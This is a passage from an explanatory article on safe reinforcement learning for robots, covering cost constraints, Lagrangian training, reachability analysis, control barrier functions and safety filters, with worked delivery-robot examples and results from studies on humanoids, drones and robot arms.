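A limit on expected cost treats the two policies alike. A chance constraint of 5% allows B but rules out A. A CVaR limit of 10 unsafe steps, or an almost-sure limit of one, allows A but rules out B. An almost-sure limit of zero rules out both.

How dangerous each policy is depends on how unsafe steps cause harm. If every unsafe step carries the same small risk of a collision, the policies are about equally dangerous, and the expected cost is a fair measure. If all the damage happens as soon as the robot gets too close, A is more dangerous, because it gets too close on every trip and B does so on only one in a hundred. If the harm builds up over time, as it would for a robot whose wheel is resting on someone's foot, 100 unsafe steps in a row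 may be far worse than 100 separate ones, which would make B more dangerous.

### When a limit on cost also limits failures

Engineers often want a chance constraint but train with an expected cost. This is safe in one direction. An episode with any unsafe steps adds 1 to the count of unsafe episodes and at least 1 to the count of unsafe steps, so

$$P(C > 0) \le \mathbb{E}[C].$$

Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below δ therefore keeps the probability of an unsafe episode below δ. Wachi and colleagues derive the same inequality by adding up the risk of each step. They report that Ono and colleagues used it in 2015 to plan for robots exploring space.

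A policy can keep the probability of an unsafe trip below a limit and still exceed the same limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. Suppose the designer will tolerate unsafe steps on 5% of trips and writes this as a limit of 0.05 on the expected number of unsafe steps per trip. Policy B has unsafe steps on only 1% of trips, which the designer would accept, but its expected number is 1, twenty times the limit. To meet the limit, it could get stuck on no more than one trip in 2,000. Training under this limit might therefore replace an acceptable policy with a slower one.

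The two conditions are equivalent if the first failure ends the episode, because $C$ can then only be 0 or 1 and its average is the probability of failure. For example, destruction of the delivery robot ends the trip, so a CMDP that allows an average of 0.005 destroyed robots per trip allows a 0.5% chance of destruction on each trip.

This works only if the costs are not discounted. Discounting shrinks the cost of a late failure just as it shrinks a late penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a policy that wrecks the robot at step 500 in 76% of episodes would still satisfy a limit of 0.005. The problem is easier to overlook with a constraint than with a penalty, because the limit looks like a probability.

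### Adjusting the penalty during training

The usual way to train under a limit on expected cost is the *Lagrangian method*, which combines return and cost into one score:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d\big).$$

The weight λ is a penalty per unit of cost. Instead of asking the designer for its value, the algorithm looks for it during training:

1. Start with some weight, such as 0 or 1.
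2. Run a batch of episodes and improve the policy, using the reward minus λ times the cost.
3. Compare the batch's average cost $\bar C$ with the limit $d$.
4. Replace λ with $\max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar C - d)\}$, where η sets the speed of adjustment, and return to step 2.

Ramirez and colleagues prefer this kind of self-adjusting penalty to a fixed one. If the robot would stay within the limit anyway, the penalty's weight drops to zero and the constraint has no effect on what the robot learns.

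The delivery robot is a good test because the answers are known. Suppose the detour is perfectly safe, the limit is a 0.5% chance of destruction, η is 20,000, and the robot always finds the best route for the current weight. At first λ is 0 and the robot goes through the crowd. Its risk is 1%, half a percentage point above the limit, so λ rises by 100. After ten such increases, λ is 1,000 and going through the crowd is no longer worthwhile. The robot takes the safe route, its risk drops to zero, and λ falls to 900. That makes the crowd worthwhile again, so the robot keeps alternating between the two routes forever.

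The robot keeps exactly to its risk limit on average over the later rounds, but no single policy in the sequence meets the designer's request to take the direct route on half of the trips. An engineer who keeps the last policy has an even chance of deploying one with twice the permitted risk. It would be better to save both policies and choose one at random before each trip, which gives the permitted risk and the best average performance that the limit allows.

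Real policies change gradually, so the swings are smoother, but they do not go away. The weight keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the policy is already improving. It overshoots, the robot becomes too cautious, and the weight drifts down until the robot takes too much risk again. Noise adds to the swings. In a batch of 1,000 trips, a policy with a true risk of 0.5% will typically lose between one and nine robots, and the algorithm reacts to each result as if the risk had changed. A smaller η dampens the swings but leaves the robot over its limit for longer at the start.

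The method has a theoretical defence. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Paternain and colleagues that, under mild conditions, the best weight gives the same score as the best policy within the limit. For the delivery robot, that weight is 910. At that penalty all mixtures of the two routes score the same, so finding the right weight does not guarantee a policy that respects the limit.

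Lee and colleagues apply the Lagrangian method to CVaR. They also hold the threshold $b$ in the CVaR formula fixed while an algorithm such as PPO trains the policy on modified rewards, and an outer loop adjusts both the threshold and the weight. However, they take CVaR over individual steps rather than episode totals, which makes the training problem much easier to solve but changes what the limit means. Policies A and B have the same proportion of unsafe steps in the long run. If episodes last 1,000 steps and there is no discounting, that proportion is one in a thousand, so CVaR at 5% over steps is 0.02 for both. For yes-or-no costs, this version adds little to a limit on the average. It is more useful when some steps are much worse than others, for example because the robot hits things with different force.

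### Two earlier alternatives

Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in 2017. At each update, CPO predicts how small changes to the policy would affect return and cost. It then chooses the change with the highest predicted return among those with an acceptable predicted cost, without using a slowly adjusted weight. If no small change is acceptable, it takes a step that lowers the cost. The predictions are based on sampled episodes and are reliable only close to the current policy, so the new policy can still exceed the limit. Wachi and colleagues list CPO among the methods that don't guarantee safety, either during training or at the end of it.

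Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues published in 2022, is meant for almost-sure limits. The robot starts each episode with a safety budget $d$ and keeps track of what is left:

$$\eta_0 = d, \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, the remaining budget is the original budget minus the costs so far. Wachi and colleagues show that keeping the total cost under $d$ is equivalent to keeping the cost of each step within the remaining budget. The algorithm adds the remaining budget to the state, much as methods for CVaR add the running total of reward, and it replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget runs out. A robot that is allowed three steps per trip too close to pedestrians can take a shortcut near them early on and keep well clear for the rest of the trip.

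An almost-sure limit is useful only if a useful policy can meet it. If every route carries some risk of destruction, an almost-sure limit of zero keeps the robot in the depot, just as an enormous penalty does. Wachi and colleagues note that these limits usually reduce reward somewhat. They say Sauté RL's guarantee covers the finished policy but not its training.

### A guarantee that covers the training run

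Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, try to keep the policy within its limit after every update. Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected return of a policy with parameters θ, and let $V(\theta)$ be its expected cost minus the limit, so that a safe policy has a $V$ of zero or less. The gradient $\nabla J$ is the direction in which return rises fastest. The algorithm, called RSGF-RL, picks the direction ξ closest to it that satisfies a safety condition:

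$$\min_{\xi}\ \tfrac12\,\|\xi - \nabla J(\theta)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha V(\theta) + \nabla V(\theta)^{\top}\xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0.$$

It then changes θ by $h\,\xi$, where $h$ is the step size.

Suppose a policy has a single parameter, raising it by one unit raises the cost by one unit, and α and β are both 1. If the cost is 0.1 below its limit, the condition allows the parameter to increase by at most 0.095, however much return a larger increase would bring. If the cost is exactly at the limit, the parameter may not increase at all. If the cost is 0.1 over the limit, the parameter must fall by at least 0.106. When the cost is far below the limit, the condition usually makes no difference, and the algorithm takes its ordinary step. The squared term keeps steps short because the estimated change in cost is less reliable for larger steps.

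The guarantee is about a run of $K$ updates. With probability at least $1-K\bar\delta$, every policy in the run satisfies

$$V(\theta_t) \le \Pi_t\,V(\theta_0) + (1-\Pi_t)\,\bar c, \qquad \Pi_t = \prod_{k<t}(1-\alpha h_k).$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the chance of a bad estimate, which the designer agrees to accept at each update, and $\bar c$ is a margin for error. The margin shrinks as the algorithm uses more episodes per update, but only down to a level set by any systematic bias in its estimates. If the first policy is safe, no later one exceeds the limit by more than $\bar c$. If the first policy is unsafe and the step size is constant, the part of the violation above the margin shrinks by a fixed percentage at each update. A designer who cannot accept any excess can tighten the limit by $\bar c$ beforehand.

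Earlier versions of RSGF-RL handled only constraints on expected total cost and needed unbiased estimates, which PPO does not supply. The new theory also covers chance constraints and allows biased estimates. In the implementation, PPO computes a step as usual. If the step meets the safety condition, the algorithm keeps it; otherwise, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest step that does.

Mestres and colleagues could not get good results from the chance constraint itself and report that it tends to stall learning, possibly because its signal is so sparse. An episode counts as failed whether it has one unsafe step or 300, so a clumsy policy that halves its unsafe steps may score no better. They therefore train with an expected total penalty, chosen so that the inequality from policies A and B applies. To keep violations to 10% of 500-step episodes, the robot receives a credit of 0.0002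 for each safe step and a penalty of 0.9998 for each unsafe one, so one unsafe step cancels the credit from about ten episodes of safe steps. In practice they reduce the credit near the edge of the safe region, which encourages the robot to keep some distance from it.

### What the theory covers in practice

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions. They mention too few episodes per update, step sizes larger than their convergence result allows, and estimates whose bias they cannot bound tightly. They also call the guarantees loose compared with the safety they observed.

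A rough calculation shows how loose the bound is. In one experiment, a humanoid robot learns to squat over about 6,000 updates, using a neural network with at least 160,000 parameters. For the guarantee to hold with 99% probability over the whole run, with an allowed estimation error of 0.1 and each component of the gradient estimate bounded by 1, the formula requires about 870 million episodes per update. The experiment used 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps each. The settings for α and $h$ are also so small that, according to the theorem, an unsafe starting policy could still have 94% of its excess cost at the end of training.

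Discounting, which they used because they found that it improved training, also weakens the link between cost and probability. With a factor of 0.99 and 500 steps, their formula multiplies the permitted 10% by about 30, giving a bound of 299%, which rules out nothing. The program averages costs over short stretches from all parts of an episode, so it probably treats late violations more strictly than the formula implies. Even so, the evidence that these robots are safe comes from the experiments, not the proofs.

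### Results on a humanoid and a drone

The first set of experiments uses the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. In the walking task, the robot must keep its body at least 0.67 metres high, tilt no more than about 20 degrees sideways or 29 degrees forwards or backwards, and keep its weight over its feet. In the other tasks, it imitates recorded human movements. When squatting, it must keep its body at least 0.4 metres off the ground, and when crawling, it must keep its body and head below 0.2 metres. Mestres and colleagues trained each policy in simulation with five random seeds and measured the share of episodes with at least one violation.

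Trained on the same task reward, RSGF-RL committed far fewer violations than plain PPO when walking and earned a similar reward. It stayed within the height limits when squatting and crawling, and PPO did not. The comparison is not very demanding, because PPO's reward did not include the safety limits.

The squatting task gives the fairest comparison because the researchers also tried three kinds of safety-aware training there. RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and better at the task. It was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with an adjustable weight, and about equally good at the task. PPO with a fixed penalty was about as safe and capable as RSGF-RL when the penalty was well chosen, but the researchers note that the right penalty varies a lot between tasks and isn't known in advance. RSGF-RL therefore needed less tuning than a fixed penalty but didn't make the robot safer than a well-chosen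 one did, and this evidence comes from one task.

In the second set, a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, flies to a target that changes every five seconds. Some obstacles move at random and others head straight for the drone. The safe region excludes anything within 0.1 metres of an obstacle or the edge of the arena, and the drone should leave that region in no more than 5% of episodes. This time PPO was penalised for entering the excluded margin and for being on course to enter it within half a second. It earned a somewhat higher return than RSGF-RL but was less safe, while RSGF-RL kept violations low throughout training. Raising the penalties made PPO unstable, though Mestres and colleagues concede that more careful tuning might have helped it.

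They say their own method needed little tuning on the drone, but its settings do differ between robots. α is 5,000 times larger for the drone than for the humanoid.

The policies then ran on the real G1 and the real Crazyflie without further training. Mestres and colleagues report that the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena, and provide videos. They do not say how many trials they ran or how many went wrong, so the hardware tests show that the policies can work outside a simulator but not how often they fail. Violating a constraint also does not always cause harm, since a squat that goes five centimetres too low counts as a violation but injures nobody and damages nothing.

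### Constraints for robots that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "fetch the mug", and outputs movements. Engineers usually start from a network already trained on large collections of images, text and robot recordings, so they cannot choose its original training objective, but they can fine-tune it under a constraint.

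*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a model that finds and fetches objects in simulated houses. The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. One cost records damage to the surroundings. It is 1 at any step in which an object unrelated to the task moves or turns by more than a set amount, and 2 if this happens to several objects at once. A second cost records dangers to the robot, such as repeated collisions with walls. Each cost has its own limit, and training adjusts the weights on the costs by the Lagrangian method. The test houses include features that tend to provoke mistakes, such as blind corners, collections of fragile objects and dangerous equipment.

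Zhang and colleagues report a cumulative cost 83.58% lower and a success rate 3.85% higher than those of FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes for task success alone. But the cost is an average that combines nudged ornaments with serious accidents, so an 84% reduction does not mean 84% fewer serious accidents.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, use a stricter measure of success, which requires the robot to reach its goal without a single violation. They tested a model without safety training, SafeVLA, and their own method on five simulated tasks, with 200 episodes each:

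| Task | Success: no constraint | Success: SafeVLA | Success: ShieldVLA | Cost: no constraint | Cost: SafeVLA | Cost: ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car among obstacles | 8% | 22% | 32% | 45.7 | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Small wheeled robot indoors | 30% | 34% | 54% | 22.2 | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 45% | 59% | 68% | 13.2 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 15% | 34% | 49% | 14.1 | 8.98 | 5.50 |
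| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 10% | 34% | 45% | 45.0 | 13.4 | 3.50 |

On the car task, SafeVLA lowers the average cost by 94%, but only 22% of episodes are both successful and free of violations. With the wheeled robot, the cost falls by a third and the share of successful, violation-free episodes hardly changes. The comparison of policies A and B applies here, because the limit on total cost reduces the amount of unsafe behaviour much faster than it produces episodes without any.

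ShieldVLA does better than SafeVLA on every task. Its success rate is 13 percentage points higher on average, and the cost reductions in the table average about 47%, although Tayal and Nambi give 57% as their headline figure. Their explanation is that a Lagrangian penalty makes the robot more cautious everywhere, even where there is no danger. ShieldVLA instead learns to estimate whether the robot's state is viable, and training optimizes only for the task in viable states and only for safety in the rest.

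To test this explanation on the wheeled robot, they kept the learned safety estimate but used it as an ordinary adjustable penalty instead of switching between task and safety. The cost was 7.8, about half of SafeVLA's, but the success rate was only 33%. Most of the drop in cost therefore seems to come from the better safety signal, and nearly all of the extra successes from the switch.

The safety signal is a weak point of all these methods because the limit applies to the recorded cost, not to the harm itself. In ShieldVLA, another neural network scores the camera images on measures such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. *SafeDojo* (2026) goes further and trains the robot's policy inside a learned video simulator, under a limit on expected cost, so that mistakes during training happen only in predicted images. If a network like this fails to detect a hazard, the robot can stay within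 its limit and still cause harm.

A limit that holds in training may also fail elsewhere. When Tayal and Nambi changed the colours and lighting of the wheeled robot's surroundings, SafeVLA's average cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7, slightly more than the unconstrained model's cost under normal conditions. ShieldVLA's rose from 6.9 to 10.7. Neither method checks the robot's movements after training. *VLSA* (2025) criticises SafeVLA for this and proposes a separate layer that enforces explicit safety limits while the robot runs.

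## How can a robot be kept from failure at every step?

A limit on total cost still lets a robot incur all of that cost in a single step. Expected return has a similar weakness. It adds up rewards over time, so a hundred good deliveries can make up for a collision. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, instead scores a run by its smallest safety margin, so nothing the robot does before or after a collision can improve the score.

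### Scoring a run by its worst moment

The designer starts with a *margin function* $\ell(s)$, which is negative in failed states and zero or positive elsewhere. For a robot that must avoid a wall, the margin can be its distance from the wall. Suppose one robot stays 5 metres from the wall for 100 steps and then runs 0.1 metres into it, while another stays 1 metre away for all 101 steps. The robot that crashed scores higher if we add up the margins (499.9 against 101), but lower if we take the smallest margin (−0.1 against 1).

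The value of a state is now the best smallest margin that the robot can still achieve from there. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, write it as

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The smallest margin of a run is either the margin now or the smallest one still to come, and the robot can influence only what is still to come. If $V(s)$ is negative, every course of action ends in failure. The states where it is zero or more are the viable states.

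This objective ignores the task, so a delivery robot that maximised only its distance from walls would not make any deliveries. Engineers therefore usually keep a task policy that maximises return and a separate safety policy that maximises the smallest margin. A *safety filter*, which some researchers call a shield, checks each action from the task policy and replaces any that would take the robot out of the viable states.

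### The last moment to brake

Suppose the delivery robot now has better brakes and can slow down by 2 metres per second squared. From 2 m/s it needs $v^2/2b = 4/4 = 1$ metre to stop, so it must start to brake at least 1 metre from the wall. If it brakes as hard as it can from distance $d$, the closest it comes to the wall is

$$V(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{4}.$$

| Distance | Speed | Margin now | Value |
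|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m/s | 3 m | 2 m |
| 1 m | 2 m/s | 1 m | 0 m |
| 0.6 m | 2 m/s | 0.6 m | −0.4 m |
| 0.6 m | 1 m/s | 0.6 m | 0.35 m |

The last two rows have the same margin, but at 2 m/s the robot needs 40 centimetres more room to stop than it has.

Brakes do not always work equally well, and reachability can allow for this by assuming the worst possible disturbance. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this version as a game in which the robot picks the best action and an opponent picks the most harmful disturbance. If wet pavement could reduce the braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot has to start braking at least 1.33 metres from the wall.

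Like other worst-case measures, this version rules out the crowd and any other route that carries a risk. Nakamura and colleagues instead average over the possible next states, which can understate the risk. If the margin is 1 when the robot gets through and −1 when someone destroys it, and the chance of destruction is 1%, the crowd scores 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and counts as safe. Averaging still lets lucky runs offset unlucky ones, even though good moments within a run can no longer offset bad ones. Nakamura and colleagues note that a designer could replace the average with CVaR or with the worst of several samples.

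### Learning the value

One line of algebra gives the value in the wall example. The exact method for most machines is to divide the states into a grid and solve the equation at every point. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the wall example has two variables and needs 10,000 points, while a drone with 12 variables would need $10^{24}$.

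Reinforcement learning can estimate the value from samples, but it needs a modified equation. Consider a robot parked for good 3 metres from a wall. Its equation is $V = \min\{3, V\}$, which is true of every number up to 3, so an algorithm that starts at −50 has no reason to move. Fisac and colleagues solved this in 2019 by adding a discount factor:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

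For the parked robot, 3 is now the only solution. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robot safety, notes that the solution approaches the original value as γ approaches 1.

Any smaller γ makes the robot look safer than it is, because discounting again amounts to a chance that the run ends early, here before the collision. Suppose the braking robot makes ten decisions a second and is moving at 2 m/s. A γ of 0.99 moves the boundary of the apparently safe states from 1 metre to 0.96 metres. A γ of 0.9 moves it to 0.69 metres, where even full braking ends in a collision at about 1.1 m/s. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that some discounted versions change the meaning of the original value, and proposes a discounted version that keeps the boundary in place.

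A learned value also has estimation errors. Nakamura and colleagues measured them on a simulated car with only three state variables, where they could compute the exact answer. They picked 250 starting states from which the exact controller always avoids the obstacle. A learned safety policy that received the car's true state failed from 4 of those states, and one that used camera images failed from 10.

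### From a proposed action to a permitted one

A *control barrier function* is a margin that a robot can always keep from shrinking too fast. In discrete time, a function $h$ qualifies if every state with $h(s) \ge 0$ offers some action for which

$$h\big(f(s,a)\big) \ge \rho\,h(s), \qquad 0 \le \rho < 1,$$

and if none of these states is a failure. With ρ at 0.9, the margin may shrink by at most a tenth per step, so it never drops below zero.

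If the robot controls its acceleration, distance to the wall alone does not qualify as a barrier, because at 2 m/s and 5 centimetres from the wall no action can prevent a collision. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, fix this by including speed in the condition. In its simplest form, the rule limits the speed towards the wall to a fixed multiple of the distance. With a multiple of 1 per second, a robot moving at 2 m/s has to stay at least 2 metres away, twice its stopping distance. At 3 m/s the rule requires braking at 3 metres per second squared, which is more than the robot can achieve, so the guarantee fails. The designer therefore has to check a barrier against the limits of the motors as well as the geometry.

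*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple filter that assumes the robot controls its velocity directly and limits its speed towards an obstacle to α times the remaining distance. If α is 1 per second and a post stands 0.5 metres straight ahead, the robot can approach it at no more than 0.5 metres per second.

1. The policy proposes moving at 1 m/s forwards and 0.4 m/s to the left.
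2. The filter works out how fast this would close the gap, which is 1 m/s.
3. It compares the result with the limit of 0.5 m/s. The proposal fails.
4. It finds the nearest velocity that passes, 0.5 m/s forwards and 0.4 m/s to the left. A proposal that had passed would go through unchanged.
5. The robot moves at that velocity until the next control step, when the filter starts again.

In symbols, with $\mathbf{a} = \nabla h$ and $b = -\alpha h$, the correction when $\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{v} < b$ is

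$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{safe}} = \mathbf{v} + \frac{(b - \mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{a}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|^2}.$$

A computer can evaluate this for thousands of simulated robots at once, because there is no optimisation problem to solve at each step.

Other filters differ mainly in when they intervene. A switching filter lets the task policy act until the value is almost zero, then hands control to the safety policy, so the braking robot keeps driving at 2 m/s until it is 1 metre from the wall, then brakes fully. A barrier filter based on the same value, with ρ at 0.9 and ten decisions a second, starts to slow the robot 3 metres from the wall. A *model predictive safety filter* works without a value function by searching at each step for a sequence of actions whose first action is close to the proposed one, and which stays within every limit and ends somewhere the robot can stay safe indefinitely.

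### Should the robot train with the filter on?

Engineers can train a policy without the filter and add it afterwards. The policy then receives corrections that it never received in training, and may keep choosing actions that would cross the limit, so that the filter has to keep correcting them. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) used a simulated Crazyflie drone to compare this approach with filtering during training. The drone had to follow a figure of eight that went slightly outside its permitted area. When the filter was used in training, the reward was also reduced according to the size of each correction, and episodes began only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan. The highest possible return was 250.

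| Training | Return with filter | Return after removing it | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

Filtering during training nearly eliminated violations. It improved return by less than 2% over a well-chosen penalty, far less than the variation between runs. The results were similar on a real Crazyflie drone after training in simulation. In five flights with the filter on, the average return, out of a possible 375, was 263.5 for the policy trained without a filter or penalty, 311.7 for one trained with a violation penalty, and 316.1 for one trained with the filter.

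The policy in the third row had come to depend on its filter, and its return collapsed to 31.2 when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter. A larger penalty for corrections preserved the return, but the drone still broke its limits without the filter.

Yang and colleagues want a policy that can do without the filter, because a humanoid's estimates of its own state are noisy and its computing power is limited. They filter actions during training and also reward the policy for proposing actions that need no correction. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random layouts:

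| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

Without a filter at deployment, the full method beats the safety reward alone by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The gap grows to about 4 points when the robot's movements are noisy. Most of the safe behaviour therefore seems to come from the reward, while the filter prevents collisions during training and makes training faster. Removing the filter after training raises the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%, which makes it a poor choice wherever a single failure matters.

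Yang and colleagues also ran their policy without a filter on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot steered around obstacles when its commands pointed straight at them, and it climbed 0.3-metre steps on which a robot running an ordinary policy caught its feet. The paper does not give the number of attempts.

Filtering a robot's actions during training need not prevent it from discovering good behaviour, though some designers worry that it will. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering does not reduce long-run performance if the filter is permissive enough. The robot and its filter together form a new environment in which the failures cannot happen, and ordinary reinforcement learning can find the best policy there. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, constrained policy optimisation achieved much less reward than filtered training for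 the same amount of experience. However, a filter that also blocks safe actions may block the best policy, which makes the filter's accuracy even more important.

### Making every available action safe

Liu and colleagues avoid corrections by changing what an action does. For each limit, they add a variable μ that measures how much room is left. The combinations of state and μ where μ matches the room left in that state form a surface, the *constraint manifold*, and the algorithm turns every action into a movement along it. Far from a limit, an action has nearly its normal effect. As the robot gets close to a limit, the part of the action that points towards it shrinks to zero.

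In the simplest example, a robot controls its speed towards a boundary. With one choice of settings, it moves at $\mu/\sqrt{1+\mu^2}$ times the commanded speed, where $\mu$ is its distance from the boundary. That is 95% of the commanded speed at 3 units, 71% at 1 unit and 10% at 0.1 units. A learning algorithm can therefore try random actions without crossing the boundary, if the model of the robot is correct.

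That made it possible to train on a real machine. Liu and colleagues had a KUKA industrial arm play air hockey, with limits on its joints and on how close it could come to the table. After training in simulation, it scored with 87% of its shots in simulation but only 12% on the real table, where the puck and the motors behaved differently. They then let it learn on the real table for 3,000 episodes, or about 24 hours, with a second robot putting the puck back. Its success rate rose to 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planner, and the arm hardly exceeded its limits in tests during training.

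This is some of the strongest hardware evidence for step-by-step safety, because the robot was still learning while the limits applied. But the task was favourable, because the table does not move and engineers could write every limit as a formula in advance.

### Failures that nobody can write as a distance

No simple formula measures how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling, so Nakamura and colleagues learn the margin from pictures. They start with a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change that state. People label recorded images as showing a failure or not, and a classifier learns to recognise failure from the latent state. The algorithm then solves the discounted safety equation inside the world model, so it can explore spills without causing more real ones.

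In one simulated task, a robot must lift a block from between two others without toppling them. An unsafe run shows the difference between recognising a failure and foreseeing it. The value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks had only begun to tip, while the classifier detected failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

In 50 runs of this task, a policy trained with a penalty for toppling succeeded in 64% of runs and toppled a block in 36%. With the latent filter, the robot succeeded in 80% and toppled a block in 20%. A filter that estimated the discounted risk of a violation was very sensitive to its threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the robot toppled blocks in 28% of runs. At 0.05, it still toppled blocks in 22% of runs and failed to finish 70%.

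Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm, using a policy they had deliberately taught to lift the bag by the wrong end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. The same filter interfered very little with a competent policy. The training data included 150 demonstrations in which the bag spilled. Spilling a bag is a tolerable failure, so these could be collected, but nobody can collect 150 examples of a robot injuring a child.

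A switching filter can also prevent the spill by stopping the robot from doing its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) show one that keeps the sweets in the bag but never lets the arm lift it. They wanted a filter that chooses the nearest safe action instead, but found two problems. A classifier's output jumps at the edge of failure, so nearly all actions look equally safe until the last moment. The value function's training data also came mostly from the safety policy's cautious movements, so its estimates for ordinary lifting were poor. After they smoothed the classifier's output and added data from the task policy, safe completions on the real arm rose from 38% to 80%.

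Both kinds of filter need new training for each new hazard. *AnySafe* (2025) trains one filter for many possible hazards, and the user specifies what to avoid with an image.

### Where the protection fails

Every filter relies on a model. In simulated air hockey, when Liu and colleagues set the arm's speed limit too high in their method, violations increased because the arm could not carry out the corrections. Even with the right speed limit, 0.1% of training episodes broke a constraint, mainly because the controller acted only 50 times a second and did not track its commands perfectly. On the real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured prediction errors as large as 0.127 but designed the filter for errors up to 0.052. They regarded the larger errors as outliers, and a proof that assumes errors stay within that bound does not cover them.

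Poor perception is as harmful. Liu and colleagues simulated a robot among ten obstacles that moved at up to half its top speed. The robot reached its goal without a collision in every run when it knew the obstacles' exact velocities, in 93% of runs when it estimated them from noisy position data, and in 55% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. A delivery robot in a crowd has to estimate the velocities of people who can change direction at any moment.

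Learned world models introduce further errors. The Skittles filter worked on bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can imagine a false but harmless future in situations its data did not cover, and adds a measure of the model's uncertainty so that the filter can avoid those situations. More data does not help if the camera cannot detect the hazard, as when an ordinary camera cannot measure temperature. Experiments in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) show that hidden hazards can make the resulting policy unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues state that their filter has no formal guarantee, since the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

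A filter can make up for such errors by blocking more actions, but then it blocks safe ones too. If the latent state is the same for a full cup and an empty one, a filter that stops every fast movement of the full cup must also stop every fast movement of the empty one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) defines the *overlap* as the share of safe actions that the latent state cannot separate from unsafe ones, and proves that no filter on that latent state can block all the recorded unsafe actions without blocking at least that share of the safe ones. Only a better latent state or another sensor can reduce the overlap.

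A filter also needs somewhere safe to take the robot, so the model predictive filter requires every plan to end in a set of states where a simple backup controller can keep the robot safe. A wheeled robot beside a wall can just stand still, but a drone has to keep flying, and a two-legged robot falls over if its motors switch off. Sometimes the filter finds no safe plan. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had to let theirs exceed the limits slightly, with a penalty, so that it could always return a plan.

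A robot may not be safe even after it stops. When the ten obstacles could move at one and a half times the robot's top speed, the robot reached its goal without a collision in only 87% of runs, even though it knew the obstacles' velocities exactly. Similarly, a delivery robot that stops within its braking distance can still be hit by a cyclist who doesn't brake.

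## How can a robot learn without the failures it would learn from?

A safety filter can keep a robot out of danger while it learns if engineers already have a model of the danger. Without such a model, the robot has to learn about failures from experience, and in plain trial and error it gets that experience by failing.

### A safe policy and a safe way to learn it

Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know the odds on either route, so it tries each one 1,000 times before choosing. The policy it learns never fails, because it always takes the safe route, but its owner loses about ten robots to the crowd while it learns. A robot can also train safely and still learn an unsafe policy. The drone that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained with a filter rarely broke its limits during training, but it broke them once they removed the filter.

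Most of the training methods described so far are meant to produce a safe final policy but allow failures during training. The Lagrangian method depends on those failures to raise the weight on cost. In the earlier example, the robot left the crowd only after ten batches over the limit, which at 1,000 trips per batch meant about 100 destroyed robots. The algorithm of Mestres and colleagues is an exception because its guarantee covers every policy in the training run.

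This problem doesn't arise when the robot trains in a simulator. Zeng and Dixit's 2,048 simulated walking robots could fall repeatedly without breaking anything, and only the finished policy had to be safe. Safe learning becomes a separate requirement when a robot's mistakes would be failures rather than misses and it has to learn on real hardware, usually because no simulator is accurate enough.

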